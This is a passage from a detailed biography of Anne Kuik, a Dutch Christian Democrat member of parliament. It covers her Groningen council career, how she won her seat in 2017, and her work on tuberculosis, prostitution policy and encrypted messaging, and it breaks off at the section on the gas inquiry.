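# Anne Kuik: the career of a Dutch Christian Democrat in parliament

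## Education, Groningen city politics and the 2017 election

Anne Kuik (born 22 January 1987) is a Dutch lawyer and former politician of the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA). She sat in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, from 23 March 2017 to 5 December 2023. Before that she spent seven years on the city council of Groningen, in the north of the country. In parliament she served on the committee that ran the parliamentary inquiry into gas extraction in Groningen. Such an inquiry is the Kamer's strongest form of investigation, and its committee can hear witnesses under oath. From April 2021 she also sat in the Presidium, the Speaker and deputy speakers who run the Kamer as an organisation. She lost her seat in the 2023 election and served for a few months in 2024 as a stand-in alderman, a member of the municipal executive, in Woudenberg.

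### How the Tweede Kamer works

Dutch voters fill the Kamer's 150 seats by proportional representation. Each party submits a ranked list of candidates, and a voter marks one name on one list. The vote counts for both the candidate and the party, whose total determines how many seats it gets. A party may file a different list in each of the country's 20 electoral districts. In 2017 the CDA filed 18 versions of its list, while the VVD, prime minister Mark Rutte's conservative-liberal party, used the same list everywhere. These figures come from the overview that the Dutch Electoral Council (Kiesraad) issued with the result, *Uitslag van de verkiezing voor de Tweede Kamer van 15 maart 2017* (2017).

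A party's seats go first to candidates whose personal votes pass a threshold, whatever their place on the list. The rest go to the other candidates in list order. Most voters choose the top name, so list order usually decides who gets a seat. Of the 150 members elected in 2017, 43 had passed the threshold, but 39 of them were high enough on the list to get in anyway, so preference votes made the difference for only four. Raymond de Roon of the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, entered the Kamer from thirteenth place with only 269 personal votes. Three candidates passed the threshold but didn't get in because their parties won no seats.

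Each party in the Kamer divides the work among its members. A member becomes spokesperson (woordvoerder) on certain subjects, which make up that member's portfolio. These subjects can be narrow. In May 2023, the CDA split the health ministry's field among several members, with Kuik taking prevention and colleagues taking youth care, medical ethics and sport. New spokespersons are not expected to know their subjects already. Kuik told the CDA members' magazine in 2021 that she knew little about development cooperation when she first got it. It took her a while to learn the field, and she then looked for places where she could add something and for problems that oddly few people were paying attention to.

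Spokespeople do much of their work in standing committees, permanent groups that each follow one policy field and question the ministers responsible for it. A member can also file a motion, a short text asking the government to do something, on which the whole Kamer votes. A motion is not binding law, and most fail. In the Tweede Kamer's *Toespraak Voorzitter* (2023), her farewell to the members who left that December, Speaker Vera Bergkamp counted 681 motions that Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals had filed himself in six years. The Kamer adopted 91 of them, or 13%. An adopted motion can still have real effects. Bergkamp credited one by Salima Belhaj, of the social-liberal party Democrats 66 (D66), with getting the Netherlands to take in more people from Afghanistan after the fall of Kabul in 2021.

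### Law studies and the Groningen council

According to biographical accounts, Kuik was born in Emmen and grew up in nearby Nieuw-Amsterdam, both in Drenthe, the province next to Groningen. She went to school in Emmen until 2005 and then went to the University of Groningen. In the same speech, Speaker Bergkamp said that Kuik came from Groningen, probably because she made her career there.

She studied Dutch law there from 2005 to 2013 and graduated in civil law and in constitutional and administrative law. While still a student, she worked on the staff of the CDA group in the city council from 2007 to 2010. She won a council seat in 2010, at 23, and became group leader in 2012.

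Like members of the Kamer, Dutch city councillors are elected from party lists, vote on motions, and send written questions to the executive, which in a city consists of the mayor and aldermen. The CDA was a minor party on Groningen's council. According to the municipality's account of the 2010 election, the party won 6.9% of the vote, down from 7.9% in 2006 and 11.4% in 2002.

Kuik led the list in the municipal election of March 2014, and the party's share slipped again, to 6.3%. The vote counts published by Gemeente Groningen make this look less bad than the percentage does:

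| Election | CDA votes | CDA share | D66 votes | D66 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 9,550 | 11.4% | 5,660 | 6.8% |
| 2006 | 6,727 | 7.9% | 4,764 | 5.6% |
| 2010 | 5,810 | 6.9% | 7,751 | 9.2% |
| 2014 | 5,648 | 6.3% | 19,167 | 21.5% |

The CDA lost 2,823 votes in Groningen between 2002 and 2006, another 917 by 2010, and only 162 in 2014 under Kuik. Its share of the vote fell faster than its number of votes because more people voted in 2014 than in 2010. D66 more than doubled its vote and became the largest party in the city.

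That result soon affected her own position. Her partner, the D66 politician Paul de Rook, had been her colleague on the city council, and the minutes of Gemeenteraad Groningen include both names in the attendance list of an earlier meeting. In May 2014 De Rook became alderman for traffic and culture, and Kuik gave up the leadership of the CDA group. Because the council checks the executive, staying on as leader would have meant directing her party's scrutiny of an executive that included her partner. She stayed on as an ordinary councillor for almost three more years.

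In 2014 she also gained some attention outside the city by coming second in the contest for best councillor in the Netherlands, behind Ron Meyer of the Socialist Party (SP), a councillor in Heerlen. The placing is better evidence of her reputation than of what she achieved as a councillor, and there is little record of her council work.

One of them is a set of written questions in the municipal archive about removing people who abuse children from the home, Gemeente Groningen's *VRAGEN van het CDA van mevrouw A. Kuik betreffende uithuisplaatsing van dader* (2013). In Dutch child protection, *uithuisplaatsing* normally means taking the child away, but Kuik applied it to the offender. The executive replied in writing. The archive files both documents under 1 January 2013, which is probably a placeholder for the year, since councils do little business on New Year's Day.

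The other record concerns her party group and does not name her. Gemeente Groningen's *Moties* (2014), a list of the motions put to the council that December, includes one on compensation for chronically ill and disabled people. The CDA filed it with the ChristenUnie (a smaller Christian party), two local parties and the Party for the Animals. Only those five parties voted for it, and it failed. The CDA did not support every such motion, though. One on entrepreneurs and poverty, from the ChristenUnie and one of the same local parties, also failed, without CDA support.

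From January 2015 to October 2016, while serving on the council, Kuik also presented programmes on NPO Radio 1, a national public station, for the Evangelische Omroep, a Protestant broadcaster. One was the night-time programme *Dit is de Nacht* ("This is the Night"). By early November 2016 she was eleventh on the CDA's list of candidates for parliament. She continued to attend council meetings during the campaign. According to Gemeenteraad Groningen's *Openbare vergadering van 15 februari 2017* (2017), the minutes of a meeting four weeks before the election, she was present up to agenda item 9a.

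### The election of 15 March 2017

Kuik stood eleventh on the CDA's list and received 15,906 votes, and the party won 19 seats. Candidates with enough personal votes can take seats ahead of those placed higher on the list, so whether her position got her in depends on where the threshold lay and who passed it.

The calculation starts from the quota, the number of votes that earns a party one full seat. There were 10,516,041 valid votes for 150 seats:

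10,516,041 ÷ 150 = 70,106.94

The CDA's 1,301,796 votes came to 18.57 quotas, which gave it 18 full seats. All parties together had 142 full seats, and the Kiesraad distributed the remaining eight, one per round. Each seat goes to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it. For the CDA this average was 1,301,796 ÷ 19, or about 68,516, the highest in the third round. That brought the party to 19 seats, six more than in 2012.

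The preference threshold is a quarter of the quota:

70,106.94 ÷ 4 = 17,526.7

A candidate therefore needed at least 17,527 votes. Kuik was 1,621 short. Six other CDA candidates did pass the threshold, and they took the first six of the party's seats. The other 13 seats went down the list in order, skipping anyone who already had one. Kuik's was the thirteenth seat overall:

| Seat | Candidate | Place on list | Votes | Won by |
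|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sybrand van Haersma Buma | 1 | 788,073 | preference votes |
| 2 | Mona Keijzer | 2 | 165,384 | preference votes |
| 3 | Pieter Omtzigt | 4 | 97,638 | preference votes |
| 4 | Maurits von Martels | 44 | 21,510 | preference votes |
| 5 | Madeleine van Toorenburg | 5 | 20,194 | preference votes |
| 6 | Martijn van Helvert | 16 | 19,106 | preference votes |
| 7 | René Peters | 3 | 11,270 | list order |
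| 8 | Raymond Knops | 6 | 12,876 | list order |
| 9 | Pieter Heerma | 7 | 1,584 | list order |
| 10 | Harry van der Molen | 8 | 8,636 | list order |
| 11 | Hanke Bruins Slot | 9 | 7,330 | list order |
| 12 | Jaco Geurts | 10 | 17,058 | list order |
| 13 | Anne Kuik | 11 | 15,906 | list order |

So Kuik owed her seat to her place on the list. She was eleventh, but Von Martels and Van Helvert, who both stood below her, moved ahead of her on personal votes, which meant the CDA had to win 13 seats for her to get in. The party had won exactly 13 in 2012, and in 2017 it won six more than she needed. The candidate in nineteenth place missed out on a seat because Von Martels moved up from 44th.

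Her personal vote was still good for a newcomer. Buma, the party leader, took 61% of the CDA vote. Kuik had the eighth-highest total of the party's 19 new members, and about ten times as many votes as Heerma, who was four places above her on the party list.

Kuik probably owed part of her vote to northerners backing a northern candidate. Bruins Slot, a woman from Utrecht two places higher on the list, got fewer than half as many votes, so Kuik's total cannot be explained only by the many Dutch voters who make a point of choosing a woman. Agnes Mulder, who lived in Assen, the capital of Drenthe, stood two places lower and got 12,013 votes. Other parties' candidates from the city of Groningen also did well. Sandra Beckerman of the SP got 15,575 votes from sixth place, and Antje Diertens of D66 got 24,691 from eighteenth. The CDA was slightly weaker in the Groningen electoral district than nationally,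 with 11.6% of the vote against 12.4%, so Kuik's result was not simply due to local support for the party.

The Kiesraad's official record of the result, *Uitslag Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2017 (getekend exemplaar)* (2017), is dated 21 March. Kuik took her seat two days later and left the Groningen council after seven years. Her first portfolio in parliament included development cooperation and vocational education.

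## First term, 2017 to 2021: health, development aid and prostitution

Besides development cooperation and vocational education, Kuik spoke for the CDA on preventive health, prostitution policy and human trafficking. She gave her maiden speech on 19 April 2017, less than four weeks after taking her seat, in a debate on vaccination and the invasive tiger mosquito. In the development debates she worked against child marriage with Achraf Bouali of D66, who later became one of her main opponents on prostitution. In late 2020 she joined the committee that prepared the gas inquiry.

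By February 2021 Kuik was third on the party's list for the next election. The CDA magazine introduced her at the time as someone who had worked hard on prevention and development cooperation and was very visible in the fight against forced prostitution, but it did not mention vocational education.

### Tuberculosis

Kuik became interested in tuberculosis through development cooperation. She told the magazine that, like most people, she had at first associated infectious diseases with AIDS and malaria. Then a British member of parliament told her that tuberculosis was the deadliest. She concluded that its "lobby" had apparently failed and decided to put the disease on the agenda herself.

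In 2018 Kuik became the first Dutch member of parliament to sign the Barcelona Declaration, an international pledge by politicians to fight tuberculosis. About 2,300 politicians from 130 countries had already signed, according to KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation's *First Dutch politician signs Barcelona Declaration* (2018). The foundation, a Dutch centre of expertise on the disease, announced her signature on 25 September, the day before a United Nations meeting on tuberculosis in New York.

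The *Barcelona Declaration* begins by stating that tuberculosis kills 1.5 million people a year, and warns that at the current rate of progress it will remain a threat for centuries. Its signatories belong to the Global TB Caucus, a network of politicians. According to the network's *Who we are*, members commit to working across political and national divides, engaging with civil society and others fighting the epidemic, and confronting the stigma attached to the disease. None of this obliges a legislator to vote for a particular law or budget. Kuik said that signing alone wouldn't eliminate tuberculosis, and promised to campaign in the months that followed.

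She said publicly that more than 4,000 people a day were dying of tuberculosis, a treatable disease. She also appealed to self-interest, saying that Dutch people who travelled to Asia, Africa or Eastern Europe could catch it and bring it home. Her title, *teringambassadeur*, was unfortunate because *tering*, an old Dutch word for tuberculosis, is now used mostly as a curse.

The network has since grown a little, to more than 2,500 members, and politicians are still signing the declaration. South Africa's Speaker and health minister did so in October 2025, according to the South African Government's *Parliament signs Barcelona Declaration on Tuberculosis*. It is much less clear whether Kuik's signature changed Dutch aid policy.

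### The proposed ban on paying for sex

Prostitution was another subject on which few voters wrote to the Kamer. The VVD's spokesperson on prostitution, who like Kuik also covered tobacco policy, said in September 2020 that smokers filled his inbox. He said only Exxpose, a Christian youth movement that wanted to make buying sex a crime, had contacted him about forced prostitution.

The Netherlands lifted its ban on brothels in 2000, partly in the hope that a legal, regulated trade would be easier to keep free of abuse. In January 2020 the television programme Nieuwsuur broadcast a four-part series on the sex industry, and a public prosecutor warned of widespread exploitation. Kuik responded with written questions, which the Kamer published with the government's answers as Kuik and Broekers-Knol (2020), *Vragen van het lid Kuik (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris*. In one, Kuik asked whether the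 state secretary for justice, Ankie Broekers-Knol of the VVD, agreed that lifting the ban had not had its intended effect.

In April 2019 Exxpose submitted more than 40,000 signatures for a citizens' initiative called "Ik ben onbetaalbaar" ("I am priceless"), which led to a full debate in the Kamer on 3 September 2020. That morning newspapers carried an interview in which Kuik called for an end to paid sex. NL Times' *Bill banning prostitution in the Netherlands to be debated Thursday* (2020) described her proposal as a bill, but it was only a motion.

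The model she wanted to follow comes from Sweden, which made buying sex a crime in 1999. The buyer is punished and the seller is not. Natasja Bos, the chair of Exxpose, told the Kamer that Sweden also offers sellers help and runs public awareness campaigns. The idea is that fewer men will buy if they risk punishment, and that a smaller market will draw in fewer women and fewer traffickers. Supporters call this the "equality model". Several other arrangements came up in the debate:

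| Arrangement | Person selling sex | Person buying sex |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands since 2000 | Legal, under rules that differ by municipality | Legal |
| Dutch government's bill of 2020 | Needs a licence, minimum age 21 | Punishable if the seller has no licence |
| Swedish model | Not punishable | Punishable |
| New Zealand model | Decriminalised, with more rights as a worker | Legal |

Kuik gave two main, independent reasons for the ban. One concerned consent. She said that a woman in prostitution who does not want sex with a man agrees because he offers money, so he has bought her consent. This objection would apply even if nobody forced women into prostitution. She denied that her argument was religious. In DutchNews.nl's *CDA wants end to paid sex* (2020), she put the emancipation and protection of women ahead of the Christian view that sex belongs in marriage.

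The other reason was abuse. Kuik said that over 95% of the women in Amsterdam's red light district came from poor parts of Eastern Europe, and that people accepted the work for these women but would never recommend it to their own daughters. She believed that a small group worked voluntarily and a much larger group was coerced, and that the law should protect the larger group. When pressed, she accepted that women who had chosen the work might no longer be able to do it legally.

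Her figures were weaker than her argument. She told the Kamer that, on the most conservative estimate, one in seven people in prostitution worldwide was a victim of trafficking. That is many people, but it doesn't show that most are coerced. She also said that 75% of people in prostitution were aged 13 to 25. She presented this as a worldwide figure in her speech, but in an earlier exchange with Bouali she had used it while describing abuses in the Netherlands.

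### Objections and replies

Kuik's opponents had plenty of time to challenge her in the debate, which is recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Burgerinitiatief "Ik ben onbetaalbaar"* (2020). Niels van den Berge of the green-left party GroenLinks had read that morning's interview with her and found it inconsistent. She had said that her concern was vulnerable women, not her moral view of sex work, but also that sex work could never be a decent occupation. He asked why, if abuse was the reason for a ban, she would not also ban horticulture, where employers exploit East European migrants. Kuik replied that workers in horticulture don't get raped, and added that her case rested on both the abuse and the nature of the work. Van den Berge had a point, because evidence on whether a ban reduces trafficking cannot settle whether money invalidates consent.

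Bouali objected that violence had increased in Ireland and HIV infections had increased in France after those countries adopted the Swedish approach, and that punishing buyers pushes both buyers and sex workers out of sight. He cited the World Health Organization, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in support of stronger rights for sex workers. Van den Berge added that a sex worker in Ireland had told him she would think three times before going to the police, because she could lose her trade.

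Kuik answered that much of the trade was already illegal and hidden, partly because of the internet, and that if a client could find a prostitute, the police could too. She dismissed Bouali's account of the research as unscientific and said that Amnesty's data were out of date. She cited France as evidence for the ban, because proceedings against traffickers there had risen by 54%. Gidi Markuszower of the PVV wanted traffickers jailed for at least twenty years, but didn't see how fining clients had caused that increase. He said that trafficking was already a crime and that the Dutch authorities weren't prosecuting it. He reminded Kuik that the justice minister came from her own party.

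The Swedish government claimed that its law had halved street prostitution within a decade, according to DutchNews.nl. But that figure leaves out women who find clients online, and Kuik herself was arguing that the internet had hidden much of the trade.

Sex workers' organisations objected to the whole approach. A spokeswoman for the Prostitution Information Centre in Amsterdam called the proposal dangerous and stigmatising, and urged politicians not to make policy without the people it affects. A year earlier, Sekswerk Expertise's *Legale Facade* (2019), a brochure on Dutch prostitution policy, had argued that many existing measures missed their goal and often reduced sex workers' rights, safety and autonomy. Kuik and her critics agreed that the Dutch system was failing, but she blamed the legal market, while they thought sex workers had too few rights.

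Broekers-Knol sided with the critics of the ban. She cited a 2018 study which found that sex workers who had no licence or worked illegally experienced violence more often than those in the licensed sector. The finding supports keeping the trade visible, but the study compared two groups under Dutch law and didn't test what happens when a country punishes every buyer. She promised an international comparison of prostitution policies and continued with her own licensing bill.

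### The vote and what followed

Kuik knew that two of the CDA's three coalition partners, the VVD and D66, opposed a ban, so she asked for less in her motion than she had in her interview. In Kuik, Van der Graaf and Van der Staaij (2020), *Motie van het lid Kuik c.s.*, she asked the government to investigate how the Netherlands could introduce the equality model and to report in the spring of 2021. The wording still presupposed that the model worked, stating as fact that Scandinavian countries had sharply reduced prostitution and exploitation. Kuik also signed a blunter motion, filed by Kees van der Staaij of the SGP, an orthodox Protestant party, that called for proposals to make buying sex a crime.

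The Kamer rejected both motions on 8 September. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Burgerinitiatief "Ik ben onbetaalbaar"* (2020), the same four parties supported each one, although Kuik had softened the request in one of them: the CDA, the ChristenUnie, the SGP and DENK, a small party with roots in the Turkish-Dutch community. Together they had won 30 of the 150 seats in 2017.

A later government letter to the Tweede Kamer apparently reported on the comparison that Broekers-Knol had promised. According to the letter, the effects of a policy depended more on the individual measures, and on how well the authorities carried them out and enforced them, than on which model a country chose. The available data hardly allowed reliable statements about the extent of trafficking. These findings weaken the basis for Kuik's confident use of the French figures and for some of her opponents'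 certainty about what a ban would do.

Kuik had more success with a narrower measure. She, Gert-Jan Segers of the ChristenUnie, Attje Kuiken of the Labour Party (PvdA) and Michiel van Nispen of the SP sponsored a bill to punish clients who buy sex from someone they could suspect is a trafficking victim. Kuiken and Van Nispen had not supported the general ban, but they agreed that clients should be held responsible for ignoring signs of coercion. The bill was already before the Senate when the Tweede Kamer debated the citizens' initiative, and parliament adopted the bill in April 2021.

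The government's licensing bill moved more slowly. Its explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*, stated that prostitution would remain legal. Kuik supported raising the minimum age to 21. In the parliamentary year 2022–2023, a member of the Tweede Kamer noted that the government was still changing the bill and that many sex workers opposed the licence. Kuik kept asking about clients' responsibility, and in October 2021 she and Mirjam Bikker of the ChristenUnie submitted questions about whether clients should have to ask a sex worker's age. Broekers-Knol (2021) answered them the following month in *Beantwoording Kamervragen*.

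In October 2020, Kuik launched a podcast, *Vrouw te koop?* ("Woman for sale?"), to expose abuses in prostitution. The CDA magazine recommended it to members as a good way to campaign at a distance while the coronavirus kept candidates off the streets.

### Tobacco and drugs

In a column titled *Eigenlijk best gek* ("Quite strange, really"), Kuik (2022) described smoking and litter as cultural phenomena that result from individual choices. She thought it sad that people needed a financial incentive to make up for antisocial behaviour, but was glad that government and society were drawing a line. She described Amsterdam's red light district as another cultural phenomenon that the Dutch had created themselves and ought to oppose.

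In the 2021 magazine interview, she called for fewer places selling cigarettes and a higher price in the next term. The Netherlands banned cigarette vending machines in 2022 and stopped supermarkets from selling tobacco in July 2024, after Kuik had left parliament. Many others had pressed for such restrictions, so it's hard to say how much she contributed.

Kuik proposed no specific measure on drugs. She said that many young people at festivals had come to see drug use as normal, and that politicians shouldn't take positions just to be liked. She thought the government should protect young people's health and set limits. Here too she held customers partly responsible for the market, and she wanted the government to make drug users aware of the abuses that their purchases help to sustain.

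Her top goal for her second term, however, concerned girls from difficult homes who didn't feel they belonged anywhere. She said recruiters picked out these girls, increasingly online, flattered them and offered them a Gucci bag for sleeping with someone.

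## Justice, privacy and encryption, 2021 to 2023

Kuik was third on the CDA's list for the election of 17 March 2021, behind the party leader, Wopke Hoekstra, and Pieter Omtzigt. Omtzigt had helped to expose the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Kuik received 32,945 votes, more than twice her total in 2017. Some of the extra votes probably came from her higher position on the list, since voters see more of the candidates near the top. This time she passed the preference threshold, so her personal votes alone would have won her a seat. Third place would have been enough anyway, even though the CDA fell from 19 seats to 15.

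The party campaigned largely online. According to the CDA magazine, more than 5,000 "social media ambassadors" shared its posts or responded to them. The campaign leader, Raymond Knops, worried that algorithms would mostly show the campaign to people who already voted CDA, and urged anyone holding an online meeting to bring people from outside the party.

In the new Kamer, Kuik kept most of her portfolio but gave up vocational education and took on security and terrorism. On 13 April, the day she became a deputy speaker, Gidi Markuszower of the PVV asked for a debate about terrorists entering the country among asylum seekers. Kuik refused to support a debate and asked for a letter from the government instead.

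Two years later her portfolio was shorter. The CDA (2023) gave her justice and security, along with preventive health, in its allocation of subjects from 10 May 2023. A colleague took development cooperation and migration, although migration fell under the justice ministry.

### Who spoke for the CDA on digital affairs

The Kamer had no standing committee on digital affairs until April 2021. A temporary committee led by Kathalijne Buitenweg of GroenLinks had concluded that members were discussing digital technology piecemeal across separate committees, and so were overlooking risks and opportunities. Harry van der Molen of the CDA and members of four other parties then filed a motion for a permanent committee. Only the PVV voted against it, according to Computable, a Dutch IT publication.

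Computable also published the first list of permanent members, which included Mustafa Amhaouch, Inge van Dijk and Jaco Geurts for the CDA. Kuik is not on the list, though Computable counted 35 permanent members and printed only 34 names. The list also leaves out the committee's 31 substitutes. The Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden* records that the Speaker appointed one of them, René Peters, at the CDA's request on 13 April. These two sources don't show whether Kuik was ever a substitute. Even if she was, that wouldn't have made her the party's spokesperson, since a substitute fills in for a permanent member.

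Other members spoke for the CDA in the committee's larger debates. Henri Bontenbal represented the party in November 2022, when the committee discussed the digital parts of several ministries' budgets together for the first time, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2022). When a VVD member warned about Chinese technology in vital infrastructure, Bontenbal asked whether the Netherlands should also be more critical of American suppliers and prefer European ones.

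By February 2023 the spokesperson was Evert Jan Slootweg, who had replaced Kuik during her leave the year before. He spoke in a debate on the government's use of algorithms, which Kuik did not attend. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) shows him pressing for a stronger supervisor. The government had given that task to the Dutch data protection authority, but Slootweg thought the result looked more like a centre of expertise. He asked whether parliament shouldn't first define in law where public bodies may use algorithms, so that the supervisor would have a standard to apply. He also wanted the public register of algorithms to explain clearly how each one worked.

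In the same speech he said that public bodies had to analyse and share data to fight human trafficking and child abuse images, and that this conflicted with people's privacy. He asked for better legal protection for citizens when an authority misuses an algorithm. Trafficking was one of Kuik's subjects, but he made this argument. The May 2023 allocation confirmed the division of work by assigning digital affairs to Slootweg.

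### Social media and online gambling

Kuik came to digital questions through her concern about the exploitation of young people. In February 2021 she told the CDA magazine about recruiters who picked out girls from difficult homes, and cited a national rapporteur's report on how hard such young people can find it to set boundaries. She thought that parents, care workers and the government knew too little about the world these young people were entering. She said that "we" did not know social media well enough, while criminals used it skilfully to find and exploit the young. She promised steps in the next term but did not name any.

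Her diagnosis was compatible with several policies. Education and training could better inform parents and care workers without requiring the police to read anyone's messages. A recruiter who approaches a girl publicly on a social network poses a different problem from one who has already moved the conversation to a private chat.

Online gambling came up in the new Kamer's first weeks. A law allowing it had taken effect on 1 April 2021, and the first providers were to receive licences from 1 October. The ChristenUnie asked to widen a planned debate about children gambling online to include match-fixing and the rest of the online market. Kuik wanted the Kamer to deal with this before 1 October, and agreed with Peter Kwint of the SP that it could do so faster in committee than in a full debate.

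### The dispute over encrypted messages

In April 2023, she and Slootweg filed a motion on encrypted messaging apps, her most far-reaching proposal on privacy. The dispute had started in 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online. It would allow a court or an independent authority to order a service with a significant risk of abuse to search for images of abuse or for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Opponents called it "chat control". The Dutch data protection authority feared that companies would watch everyone's communication, and that the AI software they would probably use would wrongly mark innocent people as suspects.

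In July 2022 the Kamer adopted a motion by Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals, which asked the government to preserve end-to-end encryption and to oppose any European proposal that made it impossible. The CDA voted against the motion while Kuik was on leave.

That December the CDA group put critical questions to the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius of the VVD. It asked whether reducing child abuse should outweigh the privacy of those involved. It also noted that Facebook, which did not use end-to-end encryption, had produced 11 million reports of online child abuse, while WhatsApp, which did, had produced 400,000. The group concluded that encryption was a major obstacle to detection. But people use the two services differently, so encryption may not explain the whole gap.

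In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), the minister declined to rank child protection above privacy in general, and pointed out that scanning could also affect the rights of people who had nothing to do with abuse. But she agreed that encryption was making the work of the police and the intelligence services harder, and often impossible. She said investigators could look for other methods in each case, but she didn't expect these always to be enough. She also noted that telecom companies had long been required to hand over tapped communication unencrypted, while messaging apps had no such duty.

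Kuik and Slootweg's motion took up these points in nearly the same words. It asked the government to make it legally possible, within a year, to require providers of strongly encrypted messaging apps to give investigators tapped messages in unencrypted form, as telecom companies already had to. The motion gave online sexual abuse as an example of the serious crimes that encryption protected, but the duty would not have been limited to that offence. It would have applied to messages that the authorities had tapped, and the motion did not ask companies to scan everybody's messages.

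### Why a company cannot simply hand over the messages

An ordinary phone call passes through the operator's network, and the operator can remove any encryption it has applied. It can therefore supply the conversation when it receives a valid order.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the receiver's devices can decode a message. The two phones first agree on a secret key without ever sending it to each other. One common method relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In a toy version, both phones start from the numbers 5 and 23, which anyone may know. The sender's phone picks the secret number 6, and the receiver's phone picks 15. Each raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and sends the other the remainder:

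5⁶ mod 23 = 8

5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19

Each phone then repeats the calculation with the number it has received:

19⁶ mod 23 = 2

8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both phones now have the number 2 and can make the key from it. The company has passed on 8 and 19 but has never seen 6, 15 or 2. Anyone could crack this small example by trying every possibility, so real apps use far larger numbers and more complex versions of the method. A tap on the company's servers then produces scrambled text, often with information about who contacted whom and when.

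A company with this system would have to change its app to obey the proposed law, since searching its files more carefully would not be enough. It could keep copies of the keys, secretly add the police to a conversation as an extra participant, or make the phone copy messages before encrypting them. Because everyone uses the same software, the company would have to build this access into the whole service, even if judges allowed the police to use it against only a handful of suspects. The motion did not specify a technique, leaving that to the government and the companies.

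### The debate of 20 April 2023

Slootweg presented the motion, and Kuik did not speak. The arguments for it recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Uitvoering motie-Van Raan c.s. over end-to-endencryptie in stand houden* are therefore his, although Kuik endorsed the request by signing the motion. He also filed another motion, which she did not sign. The third motion came from Lisa van Ginneken of D66, who wanted to strengthen the protection of encryption.

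| Motion | Filed by | Request to the government | Minister's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1009 | Slootweg | Make Dutch companies build government access into encrypted products and act against illegal content | Against, but open to a request for research |
| No. 1010 | Slootweg and Kuik | Make it possible by law to oblige messaging apps to supply tapped messages unencrypted | Against |
| No. 1011 | Van Ginneken and ten others | Reject the EU regulation if it includes scanning that threatens encryption | Strongly against |

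Van Ginneken asked Slootweg how he could reconcile his motions with Van Raan's, which the Kamer had adopted with broad support. He replied that the CDA had not supported Van Raan's motion. The telecom companies KPN and Vodafone had to give investigators their customers' communications when a crime was involved, and he saw no reason to exempt Meta, the owner of WhatsApp.

Van Ginneken called this a comparison of apples and pears. She said that people with bad intentions can also use a back door in encryption, and that she had filed the earlier motion together with Van Raan for that reason. She listed lawyers, journalists and their sources, politicians and companies with trade secrets among those who depend on encryption.

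Slootweg made a fair legal point that a suspect shouldn't escape a lawful tap merely by choosing one company's service over another's. But he did not answer the technical objection. KPN can't read a WhatsApp message sent over its network either, so the existing duty is no model for making a company open encryption to which it holds no key.

He returned to the question after the minister advised against the motion, and said he really did not understand why the law allowed taps on some communication but not on WhatsApp or Telegram. Telegram was a poor example, because its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted and the company can technically read them. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius answered that his proposal conflicted with Van Raan's motion and with the government's position on encryption since 2017. She offered to set out the differences in writing.

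She was more encouraging about his other motion, saying that if he turned it into a request for research, she could keep looking for a way to reach criminals without damaging end-to-end encryption. She compared such a solution to a unicorn that nobody had yet seen. Slootweg said he would consider rewording the motion.

The minister also reminded the Kamer that in 2021 the Netherlands had hosted 76% of the online child abuse material found in Europe. Van Ginneken replied that this figure concerned hosting, and that the authorities could tackle hosting companies and public platforms under other rules. She was right that the figure was of little use in judging encrypted chats, but the minister had a point too, because those rules would not help the police see what people sent each other privately. Van Ginneken thought the police already had powerful methods, and cited an operation in which they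 had run a chat service inside criminal networks for a year and a half and intercepted 20 million messages. Investigators can sometimes get around encryption this way without weakening it for everyone, but only if criminals choose the service that the police control.

The minister resisted Van Ginneken's own motion even more firmly. In it, Van Ginneken objected in particular to client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius said that the Netherlands was already in a minority in Europe, and that she would lose her seat at the negotiating table if she rejected every such option in advance.

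The Speaker scheduled the votes for the Tuesday after the recess. Kuik and Slootweg had little reason for optimism, because no other party had signed their motion, while Van Ginneken's had signatories from parties that together won a majority of the seats in 2021.

The European negotiations continued after Kuik left parliament. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), by late November 2025 the Danish presidency of the EU had removed compulsory scanning from the proposal but wanted to permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily, and the Dutch government planned to abstain. The CDA's speaker, Straatman, welcomed the removal and asked whether companies could still choose to scan encrypted messages on their users' phones.

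## The gas inquiry, the 2023 defeat and later work

For most of her second term, Kuik combined her portfolio with work on the inquiry into gas extraction in Groningen. The Kamer had unanimously called for one in March 2019. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Onderzoeksvoorstel voor een parlementaire enquête over de aardgaswinning in Groningen*, a preparatory committee of eight members, including Kuik, started work on 22 September 2020. Its task was to propose what the inquiry should investigate and how. Tom van der Lee of GroenLinks chaired the committee and later led the inquiry.

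### Why gas extraction caused earthquakes

The Groningen field covers about 900 square kilometres and originally held some 2,800 billion cubic metres of gas, in porous rock three kilometres underground. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, extracted it. As the gas came out, the pressure in the rock fell from 350 bar to about 80, and the layers above compressed the rock. Stress built up on the field's faults, of which there are an estimated 1,800, until the rock slipped and caused earthquakes. Much of that stress remains, so the earthquakes could continue for decades after extraction ends.

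The strongest of the Groningen earthquakes, at Huizinge on 16 August 2012, had a magnitude of only 3.6. In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie aardgaswinning Groningen* (2023), Van der Lee explained why that figure is misleading. The heaviest earthquake ever measured in the Netherlands, at Roermond in 1992, reached 5.8, but it happened more than 15 kilometres down and the layers above absorbed part of the energy, so ground acceleration at the surface was about the same in both places. Groningen's wet clay is also sensitive to vibration, and most of the houses have brick walls that were not designed to withstand earthquakes.

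By April 2023, 1,622 earthquakes had hit the region and residents had filed 277,000 damage reports. The government had a programme to strengthen about 27,000 houses, but more than ten years after the Huizinge earthquake only a third of them met the safety standard.

### The committee's powers and hearings

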